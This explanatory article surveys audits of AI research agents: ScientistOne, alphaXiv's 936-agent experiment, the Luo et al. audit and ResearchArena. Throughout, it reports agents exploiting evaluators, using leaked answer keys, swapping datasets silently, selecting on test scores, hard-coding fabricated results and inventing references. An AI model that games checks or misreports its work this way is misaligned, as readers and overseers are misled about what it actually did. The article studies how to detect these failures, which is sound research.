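One of ScientistOne's own papers passed all four checks in the audit, although its program had exploited the evaluator. The task was to rearrange a table so that successive rows sent to a language model begin with as much identical text as possible, which lets the model's server reuse earlier work. The program ordered the columns differently in different blocks of rows and then put the original column names back, which left values under the wrong headings. The evaluator counted rows and characters but didn't check whether each value was still in the right column.

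The audit reproduced the score, but it would still be an overclaim to say that the program had found a better layout, because the program had scrambled the table. Only one of the five judges objected. Two judges objected to the same trick in a DeepScientist paper, and a majority objected to it in AI-Researcher's paper, so only AI-Researcher's paper counts as a violation. Majority voting reduces false alarms, but it also misses faults that most judges overlook. If each judge independently has a 40% chance of spotting an exploit, a majority of the five will spot it only 32% of the time, whereas at least one will spot it 92% of the time.

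More computing time made this kind of exploit more common. When ScientistOne could evaluate 100 candidate solutions for this task, the auditor flagged almost none of them. With 200 evaluations it flagged about half, and with 500 about 70%. A longer search can therefore produce a higher score that is less credible, even if the evidence for it is perfectly recorded.

A number can also come from a weak experiment without any trickery. In separate tests on machine-learning competitions, the Google team let ScientistOne see its score on the test data up to 16 times and use those scores to select its best models, although the benchmark's official rules allow only one submission. The final scores are traceable but probably somewhat too high as a result. The team discloses this and explains that it wanted to imitate a live competition. Design problems are common elsewhere too. In *FARS* (2026), human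 reviewers with access to code and logs described faults in experimental design in 22.7% of 282 reviews, more often than any other integrity problem.

The Google team lists citation support and conclusions among the problems it hasn't solved. The audit's reference check only establishes that a cited work exists, so a paper can pass while citing a real study for something that study never claimed. ScientistOne's verifier also reads the abstract, but abstracts often leave out the relevant detail. Automatic judgements of support are also unreliable. In *Evidence-Ledger Adjudication for Claim-Evidence Traceability* (2026), an agent correctly judged how a piece of evidence related to a claim in 67.6% of 2,335 cases.

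Conclusions are even harder to check, because they often contain nothing that a program can look up. In some of ScientistOne's papers, the writing agent called a result "near-optimal", and the verifier did not fully catch such wording. Other papers drew restrained conclusions from the same data. The inflated sentence about loss filtering is hard to check for the same reason. "Far more accurate" contains no number, so a numerical check cannot flag it. An agent whose sentences are removed whenever a number fails to match could even learn to prefer vague praise to exact figures.

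In Li's terms, a recorded source establishes that the evidence *E* is real, but someone still has to judge whether *E* is strong enough to support the claim *C*. ScientistOne leaves most of that judgement to the language model that reads the outline. Its checks on the finished paper cover numbers, citations and methods, but not conclusions.

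## The alphaXiv experiment: 936 agents reviewing one another

Most of the systems described so far use a few agents and a fixed set of checks to produce one paper at a time. From mid-August to November 2026, alphaXiv, an open platform where researchers discuss preprints, ran an experiment in which 936 agents could read, criticise and correct one another's work. The organisers, led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of alphaXiv, published the results on 19 November as a preprint, *A Society of AI Scientists*.

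### Twelve weeks, 35 laboratories and a shared ledger

*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) reports that the experiment began with one laboratory, grew to five and ended with 35. The people running the laboratories supplied the hardware, set the budgets and chose the research topics, but were not supposed to write code, fix bugs or edit papers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. The organisers explain in Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* that each agent typically led one study from the literature review to publication. The agents published 936 studies with code and data, and exchanged about 9,500 messages in 229 chat rooms they had set up themselves.

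Most of the experiments trained or probed language models with at most 14 billion parameters, whose weights anyone can download, so other agents could check results by running the code. The agents also kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers, about 2,050 per study, to the output files they came from. Some agents audited the papers by recomputing headline findings from the saved files, and reproduced every claim they tested.

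This is good evidence that the agents seldom invented numbers. But an audit that starts from the output files can't detect a fault in the code that wrote them, and a number linked to a file can still be misattributed.

### Corrections in public

In the first laboratory, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication. They made 32 corrections, often within hours of announcing a result. Times Higher Education quotes one correction that began "IMPORTANT CORRECTION TO MY OWN HEADLINE". The agent said it was posting this straight away because something like that should not "sit unshared".

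Fei and colleagues had found that agents did the opposite, writing down a serious flaw but leaving the conclusion as it was. The alphaXiv agents had more reason to act, because others were reading their claims and might build on them. They may also have had more time. However, the 32 corrections don't show how many errors remained. The other 42 agents may have had nothing to correct or may have missed their mistakes.

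Agents also had less to gain from hiding a failed hypothesis. Maier reports that once negative results earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often. Agents reported that the results supported their main hypothesis in only 22.6% of all studies.

### A journal run by agents

In the final week, one laboratory founded the *Journal of Agent Research*, with agents as authors, editors and referees. According to *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), a Russian news report, the referees examined the code and reran experiments. But Maier says that the referees read only the text and that the editors sometimes checked the code. His account fits the cost better, because the journal handled 1,408 reviews for $52.65 in model fees. That is less than four cents per review, which would hardly pay for an agent to inspect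 and rerun an experiment.

The journal's most revealing code check happened by accident. The referees had stopped work because of a credit outage, so the agent acting as editor read the code of three waiting submissions instead. Within 15 minutes, it had found a serious mismatch between code and claim in each:

- A program that was supposed to verify answers looked them up in the answer key.
- A prompt gave the model the functions that it was supposed to discover.
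- A script replaced failed attempts with the correct answer.

The editor posted a warning. A hundred seconds later, another agent checked its own submission, found that answers from the benchmark had leaked into the experiment, and withdrew the paper. Without the leak, the measured accuracy fell from 91.7% to 64.6%, and the result was no longer statistically significant. The experiment had produced the 91.7% figure, so the figure would presumably have passed a check against the ledger, and a referee with only the text would have had little reason to doubt it.

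The text-only referees noticed many problems but were poor at recognising an honest paper. In a test with 16 flawed drafts, they caught the flaw in 11. They then raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, in which the author had disclosed the limitation. If flawed and corrected drafts were equally common, an objection would point to a flawed one only 11 times in 21, which is close to chance. The editor concluded that such referees "cannot tell a disclosed weakness from a hidden one".

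This gives authors little incentive to disclose weaknesses, although a calibrated paper needs to. Reviewers raised the objection 69% of the time when an agent hid its weakness and 63% of the time when it admitted it.

The referees also shared the authors' blind spots, because many ran on the same model families. If two-thirds of the agents use Claude and an editor picks a referee at random, the author and referee will both be Claude models about 44% of the time.

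Petter Törnberg created MoltJournal, a separate preprint server for agents, which draws review panels from different model families where possible to reduce this problem. Agents must also write reviews that an editor judges adequate before they can publish, according to Torres (2026) in *No. 036*, an issue of a newsletter on AI in science. These rules should produce more varied reviews, but reviewers from different model families can still miss a leaked answer key if none of them opens the code.

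### The 77 overturned conclusions

A guest editor of the *Journal of Agent Research* tested whether 276 of the referees' criticisms were right by turning them into scripts and running these on the data the authors had deposited. For example, a referee of the loss-filtering study might suspect that the whole gain comes from a few very short film reviews. The editor could then use a script to recompute the accuracy without those reviews and check whether the gain remains.

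| Referee's label | Criticisms tested | Headline conclusion overturned | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Major | 156 | 77 | 49% |
| Minor | 120 | 24 | 20% |

In 77 of the 156 cases, the referee had raised a major objection and the data confirmed that it invalidated the paper's main claim. Báo Mới's *Gần 1.000 tác nhân AI cùng tham gia nghiên cứu khoa học* (2026), a Vietnamese news report, likewise describes 77 of 156 main conclusions as reversed. In the other 79 cases, the main conclusion held, but the referee may still have been right about a smaller point.

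The figures count criticisms, several of which may concern the same paper, so they don't show that half of the 936 studies reached false conclusions. Maier doesn't explain how the guest editor chose the 276. An objection could qualify only if a script could test it on the available data, and papers that attract major objections are probably worse than average. He also doesn't mention a second person or agent checking the scripts or the decision that a conclusion no longer held.

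Major criticisms were about two and a half times as likely as minor ones to overturn a conclusion, so referees who saw only the text had some idea which objections mattered. Their reviews were useful as a list of things to test but much less useful as verdicts, because about half of the major objections did not overturn the main conclusion, and readers could not tell which ones from the reviews alone.

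### When "no significant difference" becomes "no effect"

The agents were weakest at interpreting their results. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, about 375 (68%) treated a non-significant result as proof that no effect existed. That count is equivalent to 40% of the studies in the experiment.

The loss-filtering study shows why this is an overclaim. Its three gains were 0.2, 1.6 and 2.7 percentage points, with an average of 1.5. A standard 95% confidence interval for the average gain is

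1.5 ± 4.30 × 1.25 / √3 ≈ 1.5 ± 3.1

where 1.25 is the standard deviation of the gains and 4.30 is the multiplier for three measurements. The interval runs from a loss of 1.6 points to a gain of 4.6. Because it includes zero, the result is not significant. But an agent that wrote "loss filtering does not improve accuracy" would be ruling out a gain of 4 points that its data allow.

To support a claim of no meaningful effect, the agent would first have to choose the smallest effect that matters, say half a point, and then get an interval entirely between −0.5 and 0.5. With the same scatter, it would need about 27 runs to narrow the interval to half a point on either side of the average, and even then the average would have to be almost exactly zero. An agent with only three runs should report that the effect could be anything from a small loss to a large gain.

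Equal credit for negative results may have made this fault more common. It removes a reason to inflate a weak positive result, but an agent can earn the same credit for an inflated negative one. The overstatement is also easy to miss, because "we found no effect" sounds modest.

In one of the cruder misreadings, agents plotted thousands of rate-limit errors, which a service returns when it receives too many requests, as a "collapse" of self-improvement. The text-only referees at the agents' journal flagged overclaiming in about three-quarters of submissions, but that figure is less certain because they also objected to weaknesses that authors had disclosed.

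### Higher marks than human preprints

The organisers also compared 202 agent papers with matched human preprints from the same months. Two Gemini models scored the full texts on a 10-point scale, without the authors' names and without the code. *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* gives these averages:

| Criterion | Agent papers | Human preprints |
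| --- | --- | --- |
| Match between claims and evidence | 9.32 | 7.23 |
| Experimental rigour | 9.02 | 7.00 |
| Novelty | 7.05 | 7.45 |
| Significance | 7.04 | 7.34 |

The organisers say in Times Higher Education that, when evaluation relied on the text alone, agents often overstated null findings and overlooked errors in experimental code. The overstated null findings seem hard to reconcile with the agents' two-point lead for calibration.

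Both findings can be true because the Gemini models compared each paper's claims with the evidence in the same paper. In the submission with the leaked answers, the fault was in the code, which the judge never saw. If its author claimed an accuracy of 91.7% and the table showed the same figure, a text-only judge could reasonably give it a high mark. Scoring the same papers again with their code, as in the ResearchArena study, would show how much the marks depend on whether the judge sees the code.

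The overstated null results are visible in the text, so they need another explanation. A judge may not penalise them if it misreads non-significant results in the same way. The scores are also relative, and human authors often misread null results too, so agent papers could contain many such errors and still be better calibrated than the average preprint. Maier gives no matching count for the human preprints.

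The scores themselves may also be unreliable. All 21 text-only judge configurations that the organisers tested failed a sanity check involving papers with scrambled words. Maier doesn't say whether the two Gemini judges were among them, but a judge that can't reliably tell a paper from a scrambled version is a poor judge of rigour. Audits cited by Ding and colleagues found that automated reviewers inflate the scores of papers written by language models. However, a general bias towards such papers can't fully explain the scores, because the same judges preferred the human papers for novelty and significance.

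Maier also reports that the agents' overall lead came entirely from the first laboratory, which used a structured pipeline for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 laboratories scored slightly below the human preprints, but the difference was not significant. This suggests that the pipeline mattered more than the presence of hundreds of other agents.

That statement can hardly be true of rigour alone unless the first laboratory wrote most of the 202 papers. The papers averaged 9.02 for rigour, compared with 7.00 for the human papers. If the other laboratories had only matched the human average, the first would have had to write at least two-thirds of the papers, even if each of its papers scored a perfect 10. Yet the count of public corrections covers only 62 agents in that laboratory, and most agents led one study. The other laboratories may therefore have scored above the human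 papers for rigour and below them for novelty or significance.

Text-only scores may also understate how much the agents lagged in originality. The novelty gap was only 0.4 points, but a closer comparison of papers on continual learning, which concerns models that learn new tasks without losing old skills, showed a much larger one. Of 166 human papers, 90% introduced something new, such as a method, a benchmark or a phenomenon, compared with 20% of 125 agent studies. The human papers also more often proposed a fix that beat the strongest baseline (76% compared with 11%). Part of this gap arises because all 166 human papers had been accepted at major conferences, whose reviewers look for novelty.

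### What the experiment could not test

All the research was computational. An agent that suspects a bug can rerun a program in minutes, whereas a chemist may need weeks and new materials to repeat an experiment. Corrections might not be as frequent in fields like chemistry, where mistakes take longer to find.

The laboratories also reported their own human involvement, and nobody has fully verified these reports, according to Báo Mới. If some operators fixed code or suggested corrections, the agents would look more reliable than they were. People also had to decide afterwards which of the 936 results deserved attention. ScientistTwo produced far fewer papers, but its developers faced a similar backlog. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) records that human reviewers read only 33 of the 86.

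The organisers conclude that "interaction among agents was not sufficient by itself to ensure scientific rigour". It is unclear whether interaction improved rigour at all, because Maier describes no comparison group of similar agents working alone, without chat rooms or reviews. The 20 agents that corrected themselves might have done so without interacting. He does mention controlled trials of one kind of interaction, in which agents that could see one another's scores crowded around an early leader instead of exploring other ideas.

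## The audit of Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist: what a finished paper hides

In the alphaXiv experiment, one agent's accuracy of 91.7% looked sound until the agent found leaked answers in its own code. More than a year earlier, in September 2025, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, published an audit that looked for this kind of fault on purpose. They examined two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and the second version of The AI Scientist, for four failures:

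- **Inappropriate benchmark selection:** the system tests its method on datasets where high scores are easy and skips harder or more representative ones.
- **Data leakage:** information from the test data reaches the training, so the score no longer shows how the method does on unseen examples.
- **Metric misuse:** the system reports the measure that flatters its result instead of the one that fits the research goal.
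- **Post-hoc selection:** the system tries several methods on the test data and reports only the one that came out best.

Luo and colleagues invented a task for the audit, because a language model may have seen well-known datasets in training and could succeed on them from memory. Each example is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red", determines whether the correct label is "accept" or "reject". The agent must build a classifier that learns the rule from examples. Because the auditors controlled the rule, the labels and the difficulty, they could design a separate experiment for each failure.

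### Choosing datasets and metrics

To test benchmark selection, the auditors gave each system 20 datasets of increasing difficulty and told it to pick four. Random five-letter names hid the difficulty, and the order of the list changed from run to run. The only clue was an invented "best previous score" for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. Each system planned 1,000 studies with these scores and 1,000 without them.

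Agent Laboratory mostly took the first four datasets on the list, whatever they were. It did so in 82% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice, and in 80% of 927 when it had no previous scores to go by. The AI Scientist spread its choices evenly over the five difficulty levels when it had no scores. With them, the easiest level's share rose from 18% to 47%. (Only about a third of its plans named any datasets.)

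I doubt that the second result reflects cherry-picking, although it looks that way. Datasets with high previous scores make high accuracy likely but leave little room for improvement, so picking datasets with low scores would be a better way to show a large gain. The AI Scientist may have treated a high score as a sign of a good dataset. Either way, its paper would rely on easy tests, which wouldn't support a claim about the task in general.

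To test for metric misuse, in which a system reports whichever metric gives the higher score, the auditors defined two equally suitable versions of accuracy. One gives more weight to strings with many different shapes, the other to strings with many different colours. They then flipped 30% of the test labels, either among the strings with the most shapes or among those with the most colours. With a simple baseline classifier, flipping labels among the strings with the most shapes lowered the shape-weighted score to 68.0% and the colour-weighted score to 71.5%. Flipping labels among the strings with the most colours lowered them to 66.6% and 61.6%, respectively.

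Agent Laboratory's choice of scores depended instead on which one its instructions listed first. When the shape-weighted score came first, the system reported only that score in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it should have been the lower one. When the colour-weighted score came first, the system reported both in 17 of 20 runs. In the other three it reported only the score that the flipped labels had favoured, but with so few runs this could easily be chance. The AI Scientist reported both scores in 22 of 40 runs and neither in 16, where it used other measures, such as the training loss. Luo and colleagues found no sign of deliberate misuse in either system, though a reader who saw only the training loss would not know that the user had asked for different scores.

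### An accuracy that should have been impossible

In the leakage experiment, the auditors randomly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels without telling the systems. A classifier that had learned the rule perfectly would disagree with every flipped label, so it should score about 80% or 70%. A score well above that suggests that the system used the test labels.

In four of its 20 runs, The AI Scientist reported scores between 97.5% and 100%. The auditors looked at the code and found that the system had replaced the dataset with a smaller sample or with data it had generated itself. It had not trained on the test labels. The paper sometimes didn't mention the substitution, and Undark (2026) describes reports that seemingly even named the original dataset as the one analysed.

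Agent Laboratory made the same substitution twice. In one run it scored 71% on part of a dataset with a ceiling of 70%, a difference that could be due to chance. In the other it used synthetic data, which it justified in its log as a way to work faster, and scored 66%. The ceiling was again 70%, so this score would not have raised suspicion.

Luo and colleagues conclude that neither system used the test data during training. Kasirzadeh says in her talk on the audit that they did, but the paper is the better source because it gives the results for each run. Its experiment could still have missed moderate leakage. Seven of Agent Laboratory's 20 runs scored below 54%, little better than chance, so a leak that added ten points would still have left them far below the ceiling.

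### Picking the winner by its test score

Both systems produce several versions of a study and use a language model to choose which one to develop or report. Sound practice is to make such choices using validation data, a portion of the data set aside for this purpose, and to use the test data only once, at the end. But in both systems, the model also has access to the test scores when it chooses.

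To find out whether the model uses test scores when choosing a candidate, the auditors took five candidates from each of 20 projects. Each project's five candidates ranked in the same order in training, validation and testing. The auditors then reversed only the test scores, so that the candidate with the best training and validation results had the worst test result. A model that did not use test scores would choose as before. Each percentage below comes from 200 choices.

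| Candidate chosen | Agent Laboratory, original scores | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, original scores | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best in training and validation | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| Worst in training and validation | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0% | 49.0% |

With the scores reversed, The AI Scientist chose the candidate with the highest test score about half the time, even though that candidate was the worst on everything else. The effect was weaker in Agent Laboratory. This is good evidence that test scores influence the choice in both systems, but the experiment doesn't measure how much this inflated the results in finished papers.

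### How ten equal methods produce a winner

Suppose an agent tests ten versions of loss filtering, each of which drops a different share of the training examples. None of them helps. All ten have a true accuracy of 80%, exactly the same as ordinary training. The agent tests each version on its own random sample of 1,600 examples, so each measured accuracy has a roughly normal error with a standard deviation of

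√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1600) = 0.01, or 1 percentage point.

Each score is equally likely to be too high or too low, but the highest of the ten is almost always too high. Its expected error is

10 ∫ *x* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)⁹ d*x* ≈ 1.54

where φ(*x*) is the density of the normal curve at *x* and Φ(*x*)⁹ is the probability that the other nine errors are all smaller than *x*. If every score fell exactly where its rank predicts, the agent would see these results:

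78.5, 79.0, 79.3, 79.6, 79.9, 80.1, 80.4, 80.7, 81.0, 81.5

A reader who sees all ten scores will recognise scatter around 80%. But the agent may report only the last one and write, "Dropping 7% of the examples raises accuracy by 1.5 points." That score matches the log, but the improvement doesn't exist. A significance test doesn't help if it ignores the other nine attempts. As with YouRA's repeated hypotheses, the risk of a lucky pass grows with every try. If each version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, the chance that at least one of ten will pass is about 40%.

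A fresh test set removes the bias. The winner was chosen partly for its luck on the old examples, and that luck doesn't carry over to 1,600 new ones. Its expected score on them is 80%, so the expected gain is zero. The new score still has an error of about a point and could come out at 81%, but an ordinary significance test is now valid. This remedy works only once, because an agent that tries another version whenever the new score is too low is selecting on the fresh test set too.

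The figure of 1.54 points is calculated for independent errors, but real errors are usually correlated because all ten versions are tested on the same examples. If those examples are easy, all ten scores rise together and no version gains an advantage. With a correlation of ρ between the errors, the expected excess falls to 1.54 × √(1 − ρ), or 0.77 points for ρ = 0.75.

Orcetra, a program that searches for the best model for a dataset, had been reporting the best of dozens of test scores. Its developers, Zhang and Zhao (2026), measured the resulting inflation in *Winning by Peeking*. It reached only 0.27 points, about a fifth of what a standard formula for independent errors predicts. But the margins were so small that this raised the share of datasets on which Orcetra beat both competitors from 32.7% to 37.5%. Unequal computing time had distorted the original comparison much more. *What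 Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, a 2026 paper on research agents, notes that heavily reused benchmarks often remain informative. Post-hoc selection is therefore most misleading when gains are small, and it would be a mistake to dismiss every result from a reused test set.

### What a reviewer can find with and without the artifacts

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI judge could detect the four failures. For each failure they assembled 200 projects, half with the failure and half without, for 800 in total. The judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, received the task description, a list of warning signs, and either the paper alone or the paper with its logs and code. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

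| Failure | Accuracy, paper alone | Accuracy, paper with logs and code |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inappropriate benchmark selection | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Post-hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

With the artifacts, the judge found 78% of the failures instead of 47%, and wrongly flagged 30% of the sound projects instead of 44%. The gain was significant for all four failures. But if one paper in ten had a given failure, only about 22% of the judge's flags would be correct, so a flag is a reason to check the code, not to reject the paper.

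The leakage row is based on artificial cases. The two systems had produced no leakage of the kind the auditors were looking for, so the auditors changed the code to mix test data into the training set and edited the logs to match. They don't mention changing the papers. If the papers stayed as they were, the text contained no sign of the leakage, and a judge given only the text was bound to score close to chance. The row shows that the judge can often recognise leakage in code, but not how often real leakage would be detectable from a paper, for instance through an implausibly high score. Some of the metric-misuse cases were artificial too.

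The 70% for post-hoc selection may be too low. The instructions in the published prompt describe post-hoc selection, but the final question is whether the paper involves data leakage. If the judge received this wording, the mistake could have led it to answer some cases incorrectly. The experiment also added logs and code together, so it can't show which helped more.

### Failures that leave no sign in the text

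Data leakage can be invisible in a paper. The agent describes the split between training and test data that it planned, but the program does something else, and the difference is visible only in the code. The same is true when a program swaps the dataset. The auditors noticed the scores of 100% because they had flipped the labels themselves, but an ordinary reader would have taken those scores as evidence of a very successful method.

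Post-hoc selection leaves no sign in a paper that omits the losing versions. The judge was instructed to look for a test score far above the training and validation scores, but a lucky gain of 1.5 points would hardly stand out. The evidence of selection is in the logs of the other nine attempts.

A specialist reading a finished paper can see that it uses only easy datasets or leaves out the usual metric, but can't tell whether the agent ran the harder test and dropped the result. The logs show this if the agent recorded the run. Luo and colleagues therefore want journals and conferences to require logs and code, though they concede that their method may miss misconduct that isn't logged.

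### What newer agents do

The two systems in the audit, the language models behind them and the judge all date from 2025 or earlier. Nobody seems to have repeated the audit on newer systems, and *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (July 2026) still relied on the original results. Other studies have tested newer agents for some of the same failures.

Leakage still occurs. *CoEvoBench* (2026), a test of agents that develop other AI systems, reports an audit of 75 runs. In 22 of them the agent accessed off-limits data or files, and in 6 it also trained on prohibited data.

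The evidence on selection is mixed. *Inference After Coding Agents* (Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich, 2026) gave four agents simulated data in which every true effect was zero and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a statistically significant result in 54% to 98% of cases, whereas a valid test of a single hypothesis would do so in 5%. The rate was 54% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 88% for GPT-6.1-Sol. Some agents corrected for the number of tests they had run, but this didn't solve the problem because they had also chosen which tests to count after seeing the data.

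But *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) found that an explicit instruction to look for results that favoured a hypothesis barely changed two agents' estimates, although it did affect one agent's verdicts. A review of code and logs in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* also found no hidden or misrepresented experiments. The difference may lie in what the agents were asked to do, because an agent that has to find an effect in data that contain none can succeed only by selecting results.

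An agent can also draw false conclusions from its experiments before it starts writing the paper. In one task of *Open-Endedness Bench* (2026), where agents tried to speed up the training of a model, 194 of 324 follow-up experiments built on an earlier improvement that wasn't real. Running the same configuration twice changed the result by more than most of the agents' modifications did.

Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that works without a fresh test set. They restart the agent on many smaller samples of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis again. If the agent chooses it in 20% of all samples, but in 40% of the samples where that analysis looks at least as favourable as it did originally, the ratio is 2, and a reported *p*-value of 0.03 becomes 0.06. In simulations, this brought the rate of false findings down to nearly 5%. The correction requires many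 extra runs and works poorly if the agent rarely repeats an analysis, as may happen with a vague request like "find me something interesting".

Newer models are also better reviewers, at least when the flaw is in the text. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) showed models two versions of an experimental plan, one with an added flaw. They showed each pair in both orders, and Claude Opus 5 picked the sound version both times for 77.9% of the pairs, compared with 25% expected from guessing. But models sometimes preferred the flawed plan because it was more specific, and one model excused a small leak because the plan disclosed it.

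## ResearchArena: the same papers reviewed with and without their code

Luo and colleagues showed that an AI judge finds more faults when it can open the logs and code, but they had planted some of those faults themselves. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, May 2026) makes a similar comparison on 117 papers that agents wrote from start to finish. Any faults in these papers were introduced by the agents.

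The ResearchArena set-up uses three coding agents: Claude Code (running Opus 4.6), Codex (GPT-5.4) and Kimi Code (K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI). Each agent wrote three papers in each of 13 areas of computer science, from compiler optimisation to computer vision. For each paper, the agent chose its own question, planned and ran the experiments, and wrote the text. The 117 papers cost about $1,000 in total.

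The scaffold is minimal, with one agent, no specialised roles and a short guideline for each stage, but the guidelines are quite strict. The agent must compare its method with at least two baselines, use the test data only once, copy every number exactly from the result files and confirm online that each reference exists. The only enforcement is the agent's own review. If it gives its work a low score, it has to revise, up to three times per stage.

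### Three kinds of review

Zhang and colleagues used the Stanford Agentic Reviewer for the manuscript-only review. This public tool scores papers from 0 to 10 on the scale of ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. For comparison, they also ran it on 200 human submissions to ICLR 2025, half of them accepted, and on 102 papers by FARS, the system that produced 100 papers in 228 hours.

For the artifact-aware review, all three agents reviewed all 117 papers. Each reviewer could read the code, logs and results but not change them, and was instructed to compare every number in the tables with the result files.

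Finally, two of the researchers together inspected each paper, its artifacts and its AI reviews. They looked for integrity problems and left judgments of novelty to the AI reviewers.

| Papers | Manuscript only | With artifacts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | 5.45 | 4.60 |
| Codex | 4.93 | 4.51 |
| Kimi Code | 4.24 | 3.38 |
| FARS | 5.06 | Not reviewed |
| ICLR 2025, accepted | 5.59 | Not reviewed |
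| ICLR 2025, rejected | 5.34 | Not reviewed |
| ICLR 2025, average submission | 5.42 | Not reviewed |

### What the manuscript-only score can tell

Claude Code's papers scored about as well as the average human submission (5.45 against 5.42). This is weak evidence of their quality, because the tool gave accepted human papers an average of only 0.25 points more than rejected ones. With 39 papers, Claude Code's average has a margin of error of about ±0.2 points, so it could match the average of either group. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, the tool would rank a random accepted paper above a random rejected one only about 60% of the time.

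Zhang and colleagues contrast the 0.25 points with a gap of 1.52 points in human reviewers' scores for the same papers. That comparison favours the human reviewers, because the conference based its decisions partly on their scores.

The tool's written comments were also less favourable to the agents than its scores. Zhang and colleagues read every review and recorded whether it recommended acceptance. The reviews recommended accepting 41% of Claude Code's papers, 13% of Codex's and 5% of Kimi Code's, compared with 52% of the human papers that ICLR had rejected. The rate for the average human submission would be about 60%, well above even the best agent's.

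### How much of the drop comes from the artifacts

Every agent's average score fell when reviewers could open the files. The largest drop was for a Kimi Code paper on compressing models trained to protect private data. It scored 5.30 when reviewers saw only the manuscript, the highest such score for any Kimi Code paper. All three reviewers who could also open the files gave it 0, the score for trivial, wrong or fabricated work under their guideline.

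However, the two conditions also used different reviewers, whose strictness varied greatly. Over the same 117 papers, Codex gave an average score of 2.89, Claude Code 3.95 and Kimi Code 5.69. The average manuscript-only score was 4.87. With Kimi Code as the only artifact-aware reviewer, the average would have risen by 0.8 points instead of falling by 0.7, and with only Codex it would have fallen by 2. The size and direction of the change therefore depend heavily on the choice of reviewers. To isolate the effect of the artifacts, the same model would have to review each paper with and without them, as in Luo and colleagues' experiment.

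Zhang and colleagues report that none of the 117 papers reached the standard of a leading venue. Their guideline set the threshold at 8, and the best paper, by Claude Code, averaged 6.00. That threshold is high, since the accepted ICLR papers averaged only 6.54 from their human reviewers. No agent paper reached 6.54 either, but Zhang and colleagues did not put any human papers through the artifact-aware review, so it is unknown how those would have scored with the same three reviewers.

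Reviewers with access to the files also didn't always use them well. One Claude Code paper about compilers claimed an evaluation on 87 test programs, but its artifacts supported only 20. Under the guideline, such a mismatch was grounds for automatic rejection, yet the paper averaged 5.33, so at least one reviewer must have given it 6 or more. Another Claude Code paper, on data cleaning, also averaged 5.33 although it overlapped heavily with earlier work that it didn't cite. The reviewers had instructions to run at least five searches for such work.

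### Three failures of rigour

In the artifact-aware reviews, experimental rigour scored lowest of the nine criteria. Zhang and colleagues then checked each paper by hand for three failures.

The first is fabricated results, a label that includes some faults that could be careless errors. A paper has a paper–artifact mismatch if its numbers differ from the result files, it describes components that the code lacks, or its stated settings differ from the configuration. References count as fabricated if they don't exist or if details such as the authors are wrong.

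An experiment is underpowered if it is too small to support its conclusion. In statistics, power is the probability of detecting a real effect. Suppose loss filtering truly adds 1.5 points and the gain varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.25 points, as in the three runs of the invented study. An experiment with three seeds would find a significant gain only about 23% of the time, and it would take eight seeds to raise this to about 80%. Zhang and colleagues also apply the word to papers that test one small dataset or one model size where readers would expect several, and to self-described pilots that offer limited evidence.

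The third failure is a mismatch between plan and execution, such as a baseline that appears in the plan but not in the code.

| | Claude Code | Codex | Kimi Code |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paper–artifact mismatch | 31% | 5% | 77% |
| Fabricated references | 36% | 8% | 72% |
| Underpowered experiments | 26% | 41% | 82% |
| Plan–execution mismatch | 18% | 21% | 33% |
| Experiments planned per paper | 10.6 | 5.7 | 13.2 |
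| Hours per paper, all stages | 13.0 | 6.8 | 4.1 |

Two people working together produced these rates. They had already seen the AI reviews and may have known which agent wrote each paper. Zhang and colleagues report no independent second count. The definitions of the two kinds of mismatch also overlap, because a component described in the paper but missing from the code could count as either.

Kimi Code fabricated the benchmark results in its paper on adapting image models. The code contained the desired results as typed-in constants and generated each "run" by adding random variation to them. The numbers were in the result files, so someone had to read the code to discover that no model had produced them.

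The agent's review of its own work often failed to prevent mismatches. Kimi Code's scores for its own experiments rose in 91% of revision rounds, and by 2.2 points on average over all rounds, but 30 of its 39 final papers still had a mismatch.

### What a fifteenfold spread implies

The rate of paper–artifact mismatch ranged from 5% to 77% across the three agents, although all three had the same guidelines. A fabrication rate for "AI agents" in general therefore means little. The models in Fei and colleagues' study also differed widely in how often they invented results.

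The spread also shows that an instruction not to fabricate isn't enough to prevent fabrication. Codex had a low fabrication rate without a verification gate, at two papers out of 39, although its true rate could be as high as 17%.

Zhang and colleagues kept their guidelines fixed, so they couldn't measure how much the scaffold matters. Each agent is also a complete product that adds its own prompts, tools and way of managing long sessions to the model. The difference between Codex and Kimi Code could come from any of these as well as from the model.

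Kimi Code planned the most experiments and finished first, spending at most about 19 minutes per planned experiment. Zhang and colleagues note that it left part of its budget unused, so lack of time doesn't explain its record. Claude Code and Codex both spent about 70 minutes per planned experiment, so the time available can't explain why their mismatch rates differ (31% and 5%) either.

Zhang and colleagues repeated Codex's papers in eight areas with eight faster graphics processors instead of one, and the average artifact-aware score fell from 4.50 to 4.26. They conclude that the bottleneck is experimental design rather than computing power. That seems right for Codex, which planned small studies in the first place, but they didn't repeat the test with the other two agents.

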